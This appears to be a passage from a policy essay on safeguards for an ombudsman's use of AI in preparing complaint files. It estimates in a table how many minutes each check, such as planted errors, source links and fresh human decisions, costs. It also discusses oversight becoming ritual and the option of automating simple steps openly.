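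The Dutch register shows how disclosure can fall short. Its entry on Avola says that the city carried out two risk assessments but not what they found. Ombudsman staff who took part in the study were more interested in how a system affects citizens than in how it works, and one said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". Since explanations can raise trust whatever they contain, an ombudsman should judge its notices by whether people use them to find mistakes rather than by whether people feel reassured.

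Someone who disputes the result could then ask for a fresh human decision. A different caseworker would have to make it, starting with the records and without seeing the AI's output or the first caseworker's conclusion. EDPS calls independent assessment by two people the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", and the experiment by Agudo and colleagues supports hiding a possibly wrong answer from the second person. In the Dutch city, by contrast, de Troya and colleagues learned that a complaint about a benefits decision goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. A fresh decision takes as much work as the original decision did without AI, and it helps only people who ask for one.

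### The minutes added to Joan's file

No published study gives the time each of these checks takes in ombudsman casework, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that without AI, the caseworker needs 200 minutes to read Derek's 400-page file, at half a minute a page, and 100 minutes to write the chronology, for a total of 300 minutes. With AI and no safeguards, she needs 60 minutes to go through the tool's chronology and search the file for anything else she wants. The tool saves her 240 minutes. She writes the reasons herself either way, so the comparison leaves that time out.

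| Safeguard | Assumption | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Key documents | 60 pages, read closely at one minute each | 60 |
| First view | A short note | 10 |
| Source links | 40 entries at 45 seconds each | 30 |
| Log | One sentence of reasons and any corrections | 5 |
| Notice to Joan | Standard wording, adapted to her case | 5 |
| Sample of accepted files | One in ten, prepared again by hand in 300 minutes | 30 |
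| Sample of refused complaints | 200 at 30 minutes each, spread over 2,000 accepted files | 3 |
| Planted errors | One test file for every 40 real ones, taking 200 minutes in all | 5 |
| Work without the tool | One file in 20, losing the 240 minutes saved | 12 |
| Fresh decision | One complainant in 20 asks, at 300 minutes each | 15 |
| Total | | 175 |

With all the safeguards, the ombudsman keeps 65 of the 240 minutes that AI would save on each file without checks, or about a fifth of the original 300. A caseworker with 30 hours a week for file preparation could prepare six files without AI, and between seven and eight with AI and all the safeguards. A manager who looked only at the saving without checks would expect 30, and a caseworker with that target would have no time for any of the checks.

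The time saved depends mostly on how much she reads. If the key documents ran to 125 pages instead of 60, checking would cancel the saving. If she had to read all 400 pages at her usual speed, preparing the file would take 75 minutes longer than it did without AI. She might make fewer mistakes, since she would have both her own reading and the software's list, but the ombudsman could no longer justify the tool as a way to save time.

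When AI saves less time, these procedures use up the saving much sooner. AI summaries saved Home Office caseworkers 23 minutes on each asylum interview. At the speeds assumed here, writing a first view and checking 17 statements against the transcript would take nearly all of that time.

An ombudsman could cut the cost by using fewer checks for simple complaints. A complaint about a lost letter, for example, may need only the links and the log. But someone has to decide which complaints are simple before anyone has read them closely, and a short, plain account of a death could be wrongly classed as simple.

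### The objection that checks become a ritual

Ten safeguards can become a box-ticking exercise, as can the EDPS checklist, which has 39 boxes. A caseworker may confirm that she has read the key documents only because the system will not let her continue otherwise. Her manager sees the tick and approves the file, and the ombudsman tells Parliament that every case has several layers of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. When they applied their template to hiring, they found that giving two people formal responsibility for oversight could leave each relying on the other.

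Adding more layers will not solve this, but some safeguards resist it better than others. A tick next to "key documents read" records only that someone clicked. Stronger safeguards produce results that can be checked, such as whether a caseworker notices a planted omission, or whether a file that a second caseworker prepares from scratch matches the first. An ombudsman short of time should cut declarations and sign-offs before it cuts these tests. It should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the tool, because a manager who has already promised savings will find reasons to keep it.

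Good tests do not make up for a poor tool. The EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed. If the ombudsman's caseworkers had to correct every other chronology, their corrections would hide the software's faults.

### Leaving AI out, or automating openly

Keeping AI out of a step removes the need to check its work there. An ombudsman might let software remove duplicate pages and index the records, but leave the chronology and reasons to the caseworker. The ombudsman would lose the 65 minutes saved in the example, but would not have to build a system of checks using samples, logs and test files. This looks sensible for complaints about deaths, where the files are complicated and a missed entry matters most. It is harder to defend if thousands of people are waiting, since saving an hour on each file would shorten the queue.

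A public body could also use AI only after the caseworker has made her own findings, to list any facts she left out. This would slow her down, so it would appeal only to bodies that want AI to improve their decisions.

For some simple steps, it may be more honest to automate openly. If software detects that someone has sent the same form twice, a person who approves 300 such closures a day adds little to the decision. The ombudsman could instead state that software closed the second form, take responsibility for the result, and let the complainant reach a person with one click or phone call. That person would need the power to reopen the case without making the complainant queue again.

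The same approach would be much riskier for the trust's letter to Joan, which takes judgement to interpret. The approach also needs a legal basis, which an ombudsman may not have. Strong appeal rights work best where the person affected can see the mistake at once, as when she receives a closure notice for a duplicate form that she never sent. If hardly anyone asked for a human, the ombudsman would still need to sample the closures to learn whether people were satisfied or had given up.
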